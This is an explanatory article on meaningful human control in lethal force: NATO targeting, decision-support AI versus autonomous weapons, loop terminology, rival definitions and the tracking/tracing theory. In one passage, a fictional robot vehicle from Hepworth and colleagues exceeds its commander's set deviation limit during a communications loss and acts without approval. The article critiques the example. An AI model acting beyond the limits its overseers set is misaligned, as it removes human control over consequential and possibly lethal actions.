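# Meaningful human control and the sharing of decisions between humans and AI in lethal force

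## How a decision to use lethal force is made and where machines enter it

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep substantial, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what it requires for two kinds of system. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the order to strike to a person. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

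The decision to kill in a planned strike by a Western air force is made in stages, largely through office work, and many people have settled parts of it before a pilot takes off. The legal researcher Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that the debate on autonomous weapons overlooks this process, and compares looking only at the weapon to "assembling a jigsaw puzzle while staring only at one corner". The account draws on military doctrine, courses and exercises that Ekelhof attended, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. It describes NATO practice, and other armed forces may work quite differently.

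### A planned air strike, from objective to assessment

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose, check, approve and strike targets. NATO divides it into six phases, which overlap and feed back into one another.

Politicians act first. The North Atlantic Council, where the member states' representatives sit, decides that NATO will intervene, sets the aims and limits of the campaign, and approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or supply depots. Then, in phase 1, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, works with the commanders of the air, land, sea and special forces components to turn those aims into military objectives and tasks.

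Phase 2, target development, takes the most time and people. Intelligence analysts study a whole enemy system, such as air defences, and look for the points where a strike would have the effect the commander wants. This can take months. Staff then check that the intelligence is correct and still current, a step NATO has left to individual nations since 2021. They also assess whether striking each candidate target would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may use force) allow it, what might happen to civilians nearby, and what would follow if nobody attacked the target. The components nominate the targets that pass these checks, a working group reviews them, and they go before a targeting board. Legal and political advisers sit on the board with representatives of the components and the nations, but the commander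 decides whether to approve each target, reject it or suspend it until better intelligence arrives.

Training slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, ISMLLW (2018), include a sample entry of the kind that such a board considers. The target is a headquarters, and the weapon is an Mk-82 bomb. The collateral damage level is 5, at which planners must estimate casualties. The entry cites intelligence from human sources and intercepted signals, and gives the reason for the strike as weakening a force that attacks civilians in Tripoli. It restricts the attack to night time. The entry fits on one slide, and the board members who approve it depend on the people who wrote this summary.

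In phase 3, specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended harm to civilians and their property. The commander uses that estimate to judge whether the harm would be excessive. In phase 4, the joint force commander gives final approval and assigns the target to a component, here the air force. The air component commander is responsible for phase 5, in which planners repeat the earlier checks in finer detail and write the mission into an air tasking order. The crew then finds the target, fixes its position, tracks it, engages it and assesses the result. Nobody releases a weapon until the crew engages the target. Phase 6 is an assessment of whether the strike worked and whether it was lawful. Lawfulness can be hard to judge from the air because a video feed does not show dead civilians under a roof, so the assessment may need people on the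 ground.

When a target appears too late for this process, NATO uses "dynamic targeting", which follows the same steps in much less time.

### The three rules that the checks apply

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, underlies most of these questions. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and requires a legal assessment before any engagement. That assessment centers on three duties.

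Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Ekelhof gives the case of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later the command centre has moved and local people have come back to the building, so a strike based on last week's file would hit a hospital. The case is harder, and allies disagree about it, when the enemy commands from one wing while doctors treat patients in another. Under NATO's text, the hospital keeps its protected status and counts as "dual use". The United States entered a reservation stating that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that it loses its protection when it is used for military purposes. Anyone who builds software to label buildings as military or civilian has to take a side in this disagreement, knowingly or not.

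Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, bombing the wrong part of an oil refinery that fuels an army could start a fire that endangers the people living nearby. That danger is plainly excessive if the strike would only delay a few supply trucks, but a commander might reasonably conclude otherwise if it would halt an armoured offensive. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, so somebody has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

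Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, for instance in choosing the weapon or the time of attack. On the training slide, the headquarters is labelled "D:250, N:12". Since it may be attacked only at night, the figures appear to be expected casualties by day and by night. If so, waiting until dark would spare more than two hundred people and delay the attack by a few hours.

### When the crew has seconds

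When a missile is heading for a ship, the crew has only seconds to respond, so no targeting board meets. NATO's doctrine expressly excludes self-defence from its targeting procedures, although Belgium recorded a reservation to make clear that the law of armed conflict also applies to self-defence.

Preparation has to replace deliberation at the moment of firing. Engineers decide in advance which radar tracks count as a threat, and a commander decides when to switch the system to automatic. After that, the American Phalanx gun, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at targets on their own. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explains that Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system have had automatic modes since the 1980s to handle raids too large for human operators.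 Crews can take back control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

Both people and machines have failed under this pressure. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, blames the cognitive overload of commanders who faced several threats at once, and thinks better automation might have prevented the disaster, though this can't be tested. But in Iraq in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18, a case that Ekelhof lists among the killings of friendly forces with automated weapons.

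### Where AI comes in

AI enters a planned strike at two places, far apart in the process.

Decision support is used early, mostly in phase 2, because intelligence staff have more data than they can look at. One Pentagon specialist interviewed by Ekelhof estimated that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and other evidence also suggests that their workload is heavy. When Ekelhof wrote, American analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the video that drones sent back. A single feed occupied at least three technicians, and analysts spent four fifths of their time looking, counting and typing the results into spreadsheets. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software label this footage. NATO has also struggled to prepare enough targets. In Libya in 2011, as in the Balkans in the 1990s, it overestimated how many it could prepare and ran out within days or weeks.

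The range of such tools has since grown. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe image models that pick out tanks and soldiers in live sensor feeds, other models that sift intercepted calls and social media posts, and language models that draft briefings. Some systems generate and rank courses of action. Palantir sells a platform, MetaConstellation, that combines satellite, radar and other data. The company says the platform alerts an operator when conditions set by the user are met. An operator is the person who works a system or approves its output. Wood and colleagues caution that press reports on Palantir often repeat its marketing.

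Autonomous weapons enter late, in phase 5, where a person would otherwise pick out the individual target and fire. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United Nations describes them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. American policy emphasizes target selection. In Work's summary, a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target or a specific group of targets before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a person activates it.

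That is less clear-cut when applied to particular weapons. The CBU-105, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but the group may be spread over 15 acres. The experimental LOCAAS could search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its library of approved targets. The United States tested it successfully but never fielded it. Defence leaders feared that it would hit the wrong target, and their fear grew with the size of the search area and the length of the mission.

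### Why the line blurs

Formally, decision support and autonomous weapons differ in whether a person decides on each target. But an operator who receives recommended targets every day, checks the first few dozen, and finds nearly all of them sound may start to check less, because checking takes time and seldom changes anything. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In the extreme case, the software in practice selects the target and the operator only clicks to approve it. The operator's ability to refuse still matters for law and for blame, but it makes little difference to the people at the target if the operator never uses it.

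Routine is one problem; another is that software shapes what the operator believes before any question of approval comes up, by choosing which images to show and attaching labels such as "weapon" or "hostile intent". Someone who sees only the flagged footage cannot notice what the software passed over. For this reason, Ekelhof thought that unarmed software could influence targeting at least as much as an autonomous weapon. In the same article, Ekelhof allows that a better picture of the battlefield might instead give people more control over what they attack.

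Wood and colleagues object to calling both kinds of system "AI", because a criticism of one may not apply to the other. Their objection is reasonable, since an autonomous weapon must recognise its target through its own sensors, with nobody there to correct it, whereas a lawyer and a commander must still review a recommended target. But how well this review prevents mistakes depends on how carefully they do it.

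### In, on and out of the loop

Three shorthand terms for the person's role are common in the debate. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. Some experimental unmanned combat aircraft reportedly identify a threat and send the data to an operator, who verifies it and approves or rejects the strike. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself and a person can only stop it, as with Aegis in its automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the strike after activation. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979, for example, sat anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one.

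Specialists do not apply the labels consistently. Work places Patriot and Aegis on the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military AI, places the very similar Phalanx and Iron Dome out of the loop because a human's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. The entry also considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area but that its commander can switch off. It treats the difference between being on and out of the loop as one of degree, which seems right because a veto is useful only if the person has time to use it.

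The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position but not what that person knows, how long they have, or whether they could realistically say no. An operator in the loop who has a few seconds and a red box on a screen may be deciding almost nothing. The officers who laid CAPTOR mines were out of the loop once the mines were active, but they had already settled much of what the mines could attack. No civilian objects operated at that depth, the mines ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. American policy accordingly does not require a human in or on the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and has senior officials review new kinds of autonomous weapon. Critics reply that control is meaningful only if a person can step in and shut the weapon down at any stage of the attack.

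### Dates in the debate

- 2009: By this year, according to Work, American weapon designers are asking the Pentagon how much autonomy it will allow.
- 21 November 2012: The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.
- 2013: The British organisation Article 36 puts forward the phrase "meaningful human control".
- 2014: States begin discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).
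- 2019: The CCW states adopt eleven guiding principles and agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force.
- 25 January 2023: The United States updates Directive 3000.09.
- 28 August 2026: The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a working paper (ICRC), proposes elements for a binding treaty.
- September 2026: The CCW's expert group adopts a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down.
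- 21 November 2026: The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, with its legal form left open.
- 24 November 2026: The president of the ICRC tells the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

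## What meaningful human control requires

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine, published in 2011, was less restrictive. It described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. It called letting the aircraft fire on its own sensor readings, without human approval, "only a small technical step". According to the doctrine, this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles.

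The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36's reply to both statements. Article 36, an NGO that works on weapons law, had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots the year before. It pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so the minister's promise would rule out nothing if that were enough. Article 36 asked the government to commit to meaningful control over each individual attack, which it thought required at least three things. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why any particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

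In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that meaningful control must amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. A background paper that Article 36 prepared for the Geneva talks in April 2016 gives two premises for this view. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to reach a threshold that the word "meaningful" does not specify.

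### Three definitions

The same 2016 paper lists four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the surroundings. A person must judge and act in time, and may need a way to intervene if the weapon operates for a long time. Accountability should cover the commander and the people who produce the technology and supply the information.

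The paper's most useful reasoning is about space and time. A commander predicts what a weapon will do by combining knowledge of the weapon with knowledge of the place. Knowledge of the place gets worse as the area grows and the hours pass, because people come and go, and the commander's purpose may change too. A larger area or a longer operation therefore means less control when the surroundings are equally complex, though a wide stretch of sea may be easier to know than a small patch of land.

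Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with weapons that armed forces already use. They looked at infantry squads, pilots, naval crews and missile-defence crews, and asked what control looks like in each case. They arrived at three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
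- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that control over it is effective.

This starting point led them to reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. In 2014, ICRAC had called for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody using a catapult had such awareness, and that a person who has thrown a rock cannot call it back. Soldiers have hardly ever met ICRAC's standard, so it cannot show what is new about autonomy. This is a good argument against requiring "full" awareness, but a definition based on present practice is poorly suited to identifying faults in that practice.

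A third definition starts from the arguments against autonomous weapons. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini derive a role for humans from each of three such arguments: that these weapons would break humanitarian law, that nobody would answer for the harm, and that killing by machine offends human dignity. Humans must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not turn into an attack on civilians. Their involvement must secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. And humans must make the decisions that affect people's lives, because machines are not moral agents.

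Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one fixed amount of human involvement can serve these functions for every weapon. They use five levels, which they adapted slightly from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
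4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of the mission set at activation, and no person takes any further part.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the rule. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be enough for a planned strike, since people have already chosen the target and need only confirm that nothing has changed. Level 3 would also be the minimum for a robot sentry on a closed border, where there are no civilians but somebody should still check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive system such as Iron Dome. A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm would need control closer to levels 1 and 2. The proposal includes no exception for level 5.

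The levels distinguish choosing among several suggestions from approving a single one, while "in the loop" covers both. But neither the levels nor the loop labels specify what the person knows or how long they have to decide. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add duties of training and design, and concede that systems built on deep neural networks cannot yet provide good enough explanations of their behavior.

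| | Operator | Weapon | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2016) | Has accurate information; judges and acts in good time | Predictable, reliable and transparent; open to intervention if it runs for long | Holds to account the commander and those who supply technology and information |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Decides consciously, knowing enough to ensure the act is lawful | Designed and tested for effective control | Trains operators; can identify who decided to use force |
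| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Catches malfunctions and takes the moral decision, normally by choosing the target | Gives understandable information and reasons | Trains against automation bias; agrees exceptions with other states |

The definitions also bear on an unsettled legal question. Horowitz and Scharre describe one camp that treats meaningful human control as a way to ensure that armed forces obey existing law, and another that treats it as a new principle alongside distinction and proportionality. On the second view, a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal. Article 36 takes an intermediate position, holding that the law already expects people to judge each attack but that states should say so explicitly before practice weakens that expectation.

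### The button, the missile and the mine

Horowitz and Scharre give the standard test case, which they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and must press a button that fires a weapon every time a light bulb comes on. The person is fully in the loop, since nothing fires without them, but they control nothing that matters because they don't know what the light means or what the weapon will hit. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, calls such a person a rubber stamp and probably a legal and moral scapegoat.

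All three definitions exclude the button-presser, so the case does not help to choose between them. Suppose instead that the light comes on only when well-tested software has recognised an enemy tank, and the person knows this. The person then knows that the software is usually right, but nothing about this particular tank or who is standing beside it. In an empty desert, that might be enough to meet Horowitz and Scharre's requirement of lawfulness, but Article 36 would still ask why the software picked out this object.

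A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond sight is in some ways like the person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, there may be only seconds to decide, and a computer steers the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre nevertheless count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the overall situation to judge whether this engagement is lawful. ICRAC's standard would exclude the pilot, who lacks full awareness, but Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information does not necessarily do so. On Sharkey's scale this is level 1, or level 2 if the aircraft's computer proposes the target. All this assumes that the pilot adds some judgment to the information on the display. A pilot who fires whenever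 the display marks an aircraft as hostile is in the same position as the button-presser.

The landmine is the hardest of the three. Somebody lays it deliberately and may understand it perfectly. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes the predictability of a system's actions from the predictability of their results. The person who lays a mine can know what weight will set it off, but not who will step on it in three years' time. On Article 36's reasoning, control diminishes as time passes. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to put the mine at level 5. Horowitz and Scharre set no time limit, so whether the mine is under meaningful control by their standard depends on their information requirement. A soldier who mines a fenced and guarded field for one night might know enough, but nobody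 can know enough about the next ten years.

States have dealt with part of this problem by limiting how long a weapon can stay active. UNIDIR cites a 1907 Hague convention, which limits the active life of unanchored sea mines, and a protocol to the CCW, which does the same for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. Neither rule requires a person in the loop. The remedy is disputed. According to Crootof, campaigners argued that existing law already banned all anti-personnel mines as indiscriminate, while the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such. UNIDIR also questions whether a time limit on autonomous weapons would achieve much if the user could reactivate the system whenever the limit expired.

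### Judgement, oversight and certification

Several related terms compete with meaningful human control. The best known is the American standard of appropriate human judgment, and Davidovic (2022) described meaningful human control as outdated by comparison. Heather Roff, who worked on meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36 from 2014, disagrees. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a post for CERL, an American centre on ethics and the rule of law, Roff argues that the two terms are equivalent, given commanders' legal obligations.

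In the ordinary sense of the words, a person can exercise judgement without having control. Judgement happens in a person's head, and control means that it affects what the weapon does. An analyst may correctly conclude that a strike would be unlawful but have no means of stopping it. Article 36 explicitly links the two, stating that people need control in order to act on the legal judgement they have made.

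Oversight fails when a person can stop a weapon but lacks the knowledge or time to decide well whether to do so. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that work under human supervision. Control over these systems consists of setting the rules for engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and overseeing it, which means watching it in case the situation changes.

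In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot proposed certifying weapons before use as a possible alternative to human control. Testing fits any of the definitions, and Horowitz and Scharre include it in their third component, but it is doubtful that it can replace the other requirements. A legal review assesses whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, as Roff observes, and meaningful human control covers more than that. For example, a certified missile is still the wrong weapon to use if the commander knows nothing about the village it is flying towards.

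### The charge of vagueness

Almost everyone supports meaningful human control, and Crootof suspects that this is partly because supporters don't have to agree on what it means. One state may think it requires informed human approval of every action a weapon takes, another may accept a human veto, and a third may consider the original programming sufficient. More detailed definitions don't settle the disagreement, because states can just as easily disagree about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training."

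Crootof nevertheless defends the phrase. Governments often accept a broad principle first and work out its content later. They did this with the right to life, and they still disagree about what it means for abortion and capital punishment. The law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules are clear in extreme cases, but people can honestly disagree about the cases in between. Article 36 adds that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague as "meaningful" until states defined them. According to Roff, Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states into negotiations.

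This defence depends on the rule being given more specific content, and little has been added so far. Roff reviewed ten years of debate and found that it had produced little clarity. The comparison with older rules of war is partly fair, but a rule gains content when states apply it, and the CCW states have not yet adopted this one.

Crootof also argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions should set a minimum standard, so that no interpretation of meaningful human control may leave civilians or soldiers worse protected. For example, a commander might be able to attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber keeps a human closer to the act, but the guided munition may well kill fewer bystanders and puts no crew at risk. An interpretation that favoured the bomber because it has a pilot would not meet the minimum standard.

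Holland Michel (2026) makes the newest version of the complaint in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, arguing that "meaningful" is vague and also too passive, since an army can install every mechanism of control without requiring anyone to use it. Holland Michel prefers "mindful" control by a user who is present, undistracted and alert to their own tiredness and bias. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has suggested "meaningful human deliberation" for similar reasons.

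One of Holland Michel's proposals is concrete and useful: the weapon's interface could require the user to check another source for nearby civilians before approving an attack. The new adjective, "mindful", is less convincing. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable, but after a strike investigators would find it hard to establish how attentive the user had been. Holland Michel also holds that nobody can rush a mindful act, but a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. The idea is not entirely new either, since Article 36 had already ruled out operators without "cognitive clarity or awareness" in 2016.

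### Software as human control

A different objection is that autonomous weapons are already under human control. *Autonomous control is human control*, an ICRC blog post that does not state the organisation's official position, argues roughly that people write the software that determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. This is true even if the software learns, since people also wrote the process by which it learns. A machine, on this view, does not make decisions in the sense that people do. The choice between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one is therefore a choice between a procedure that people wrote earlier and a decision that a person makes at the time.

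According to the post, meaningful control consists of whatever human or technical measures will keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent. Those measures will include a person in the loop only in some cases.

One reader of the post asked how programmers could control what a machine learns after they have finished with it. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what the weapon can learn and verify that its behaviour stays within those limits, but whether each behaviour it learns would need a new legal review remained an open question. Another reader doubted that a programmer's decision about software architecture corresponds to the judgement that a particular object is a military target.

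The second objection is more serious, and Article 36's reading of the law supports it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a target must offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A programmer who finished work two years earlier cannot know those circumstances. The ICRC post's answer is that the person who activates the weapon decides to attack and relies on the software to carry out that decision. But then whether control is sufficient depends on what that person knows about the place, the time and the weapon, which is what Article 36 asks about. The argument shows that "human decision or machine decision" is a poor description of the choice, but not that programming is sufficient control. The post itself accepts that operators may end up making only broad, "policy-like decisions" while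 software selects the individual targets.

### One attack or the whole process

Article 36 ties control to individual attacks because the law does. An attack can include several targets, but it must be limited in space and time for legal judgement to remain meaningful. If commanders judged only whole campaigns, they could approve an operation that looked acceptable overall but contained many unlawful strikes. The organisation fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the idea of "an attack" in this direction. In its example of a weapon sent against a group of vehicles, a commander may know a small area well enough to judge the attack, but knows less about what lies between the vehicles as they spread out. The law sets no point at which the commander's judgement becomes unreasonable.

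Critics of this approach object that people exercise control at many points besides the attack. When a squad storms a building, one officer has set the rules of engagement, another has ordered the mission, and a soldier in the doorway has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. Horowitz and Scharre consider all these decisions meaningful and ask why the attack should be the level that counts. Ekelhof's account of NATO targeting supports the objection, since many people have shaped a planned strike before the crew takes off. Roff goes further in the CERL post, arguing that control has never meant a hand on the weapon but consists of processes and rules that people maintain before, during and after a war.

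The Dutch government concluded from this wider view that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for a known target on a map. It works badly for a weapon that circles for hours searching for a target, because the facts that justified the launch may have changed.

Article 36 can accept most of the objection. In its 2016 paper, it allows that the necessary information may come from a large system of people and machines, but insists that the information must come together at some point in one informed judgement. That seems right, because in a long process without such a point, everyone involved can assume somebody else has checked.

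### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "control". In the Australian military doctrine they cite, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and means directing how others carry out their orders. Western armies generally profess "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and lets subordinates work out the method. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat autonomous machines in a similar way. They argue that close supervision fails when the enemy jams the radio link, and that it sacrifices the speed that armed forces wanted from the machine.

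Devitt had already used the term in 2023 for a scheme of "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients write in case they later cannot decide for themselves.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their own version with a fictional evacuation. An unconscious soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander assigns the evacuation to a robot vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one, prioritises concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

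The story is a little too favourable to the proposal. The mission is to save a life, the only loss from the breach is a few minutes, and the commander can remedy the breach by approving it afterwards. If the vehicle had been searching for people to attack, exceeding its limits during a communications failure would be exactly what critics of autonomous weapons fear, and later approval could not undo any deaths it had caused. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, which mission command relies on among humans, does not carry over to machines, and that shared understanding and disciplined initiative carry over only in part.

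Their case against control also depends on defining it narrowly, as direct oversight with the capacity to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, accept weapons that nobody can recall after launch, and Roff rejects any requirement of physical control. A clear purpose, firm limits, a tested machine and a trained commander would meet much of what Horowitz, Scharre and Roff require. "Command" may be a better description of how officers work than "control", but changing the word does not settle how tight the limits must be before a machine may use force.

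### Kwik's framework

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for what existing definitions had in common. He reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic articles from 2013 onwards and identified five core elements: awareness, weaponeering (fitting the weapon to the target), control of the context in which the weapon operates, prediction and accountability.

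Kwik also puts the elements in order, starting with awareness, which informs both the choice of weapon and the limits on where and when it operates. Awareness and those limits together let the user predict the effects, and accountability comes last. Someone who misunderstands the weapon will therefore choose it badly, set the wrong limits and fail to foresee the harm, and may escape liability because they lacked knowledge or intent.

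Awareness can fail in three ways, which roughly match the hard cases. The person may not understand the system, like the button-presser with the light bulb. They may trust it too much, like a pilot who fires at every symbol marked hostile. Or they may not know the surroundings, as with a mine that has lain in the ground for years. An investigator could use the scheme to find where control broke down, and a planner could use it before an attack to identify unanswered questions.

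A peer reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* singled out the idea that predictability and accountability are goals of control rather than parts of it. The reviewer also thought the article might underestimate how opaque AI can be, and noted that its author, Kwik, was very reluctant to take sides in the few real controversies that remained. Those controversies are largely about how much is acceptable. With Kwik's framework, a commander about to launch a loitering weapon would know to ask how well the crew understands it, what else is in the area and how long it will stay there, but would still have to decide whether forty minutes over a town is too long.

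## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Policy definitions of meaningful human control list what people need, such as information and time, but rarely explain why these amount to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers an explanation. It takes a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions and extends it to actions they carry out through machines.

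### Guidance control

The theory comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They asked what separates an ordinary act, for which a person can fairly be blamed, from an act done under addiction or brainwashing. Their answer was "guidance control". Its two conditions concern the mechanism of the act, meaning the process that produced it.

The mechanism must be at least moderately responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it must allow the person to recognise a strong reason to act or not to act, and to change their behaviour accordingly. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that they ought to go out, yet the phobia keeps them indoors. They are not responsible for staying inside, because the reason has no effect on their behaviour.

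The mechanism must also be the person's own. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but somebody else installed the mechanism. People own a mechanism when they believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns that method and remains responsible for the outcome.

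Fischer and Ravizza's theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. If responsibility depended on a uniquely human power to escape causation, delegating part of a decision to a machine might automatically destroy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also borrow the idea that the mind extends into the tools people use. They treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which a person acts, and apply both conditions to the whole. Many of the account's difficulties start with this step, because a weapon, unlike a mind, involves many people.

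### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition adapts the requirement of responding to reasons. It requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate people from the effects. The system includes the operators and their interfaces as well as the machine.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Imagine a viewer who leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. Rain stops play, the broadcaster switches to last year's final, and the viewer comes back, sees Federer win and turns off the television. Federer then wins the real match too. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick required that the belief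 would change if the facts did. For a sensor that checks a target for children, this gives two conditions:

- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Both conditions concern what would happen in many possible situations, so a good record is not enough. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon also needs a second link, from reasons to behaviour. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour must change with them.

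The tracing condition adapts the requirement of ownership. The system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what using it might cause, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Tracing can reach back to earlier decisions. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink.

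Each condition excludes cases that the other allows. A weapon without tracking is like the person with agoraphobia, since its human users cause its behaviour but their reasons do not shape it. A weapon with tracking but no tracing is like the brainwashed person, since it responds to reasons but nobody has taken responsibility for the process that produces its behaviour.

### A drone and an ambulance convoy

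Suppose a commander sends a patrol drone over a valley to strike armoured vehicles, and a convoy of armoured ambulances marked with red crosses drives in. The commander has a reason to destroy enemy armour and a reason to spare medical vehicles.

Both conditions can hold. Engineers have equipped the drone with cameras and software that recognise the red cross, and have tested them in dust, at dusk and from odd angles. The commander has trained with the drone and knows that the software cannot recognise a muddy emblem, so does not fly the drone after rain. The commander also accepts responsibility for any wrongful strike. The drone detects the crosses and does not attack the convoy, though it would have attacked similar enemy vehicles without them.

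In a variant that changes only the design, the engineers remove the cameras to save weight and leave a radar and a heat sensor, neither of which can detect paint. The commander knows this but relies on a mistaken report that no ambulances are in the valley, and the drone destroys the convoy. Tracking fails because the painted crosses made no difference to what the drone did. Tracing still holds because the commander understood the machine, the risk and their own responsibility.

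The army could have restored tracking without changing the drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can also change the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes so they never meet cyclists. If ambulances had used an agreed road and the drone had been unable to fly near it, the whole arrangement would have responded to the reason for sparing them.

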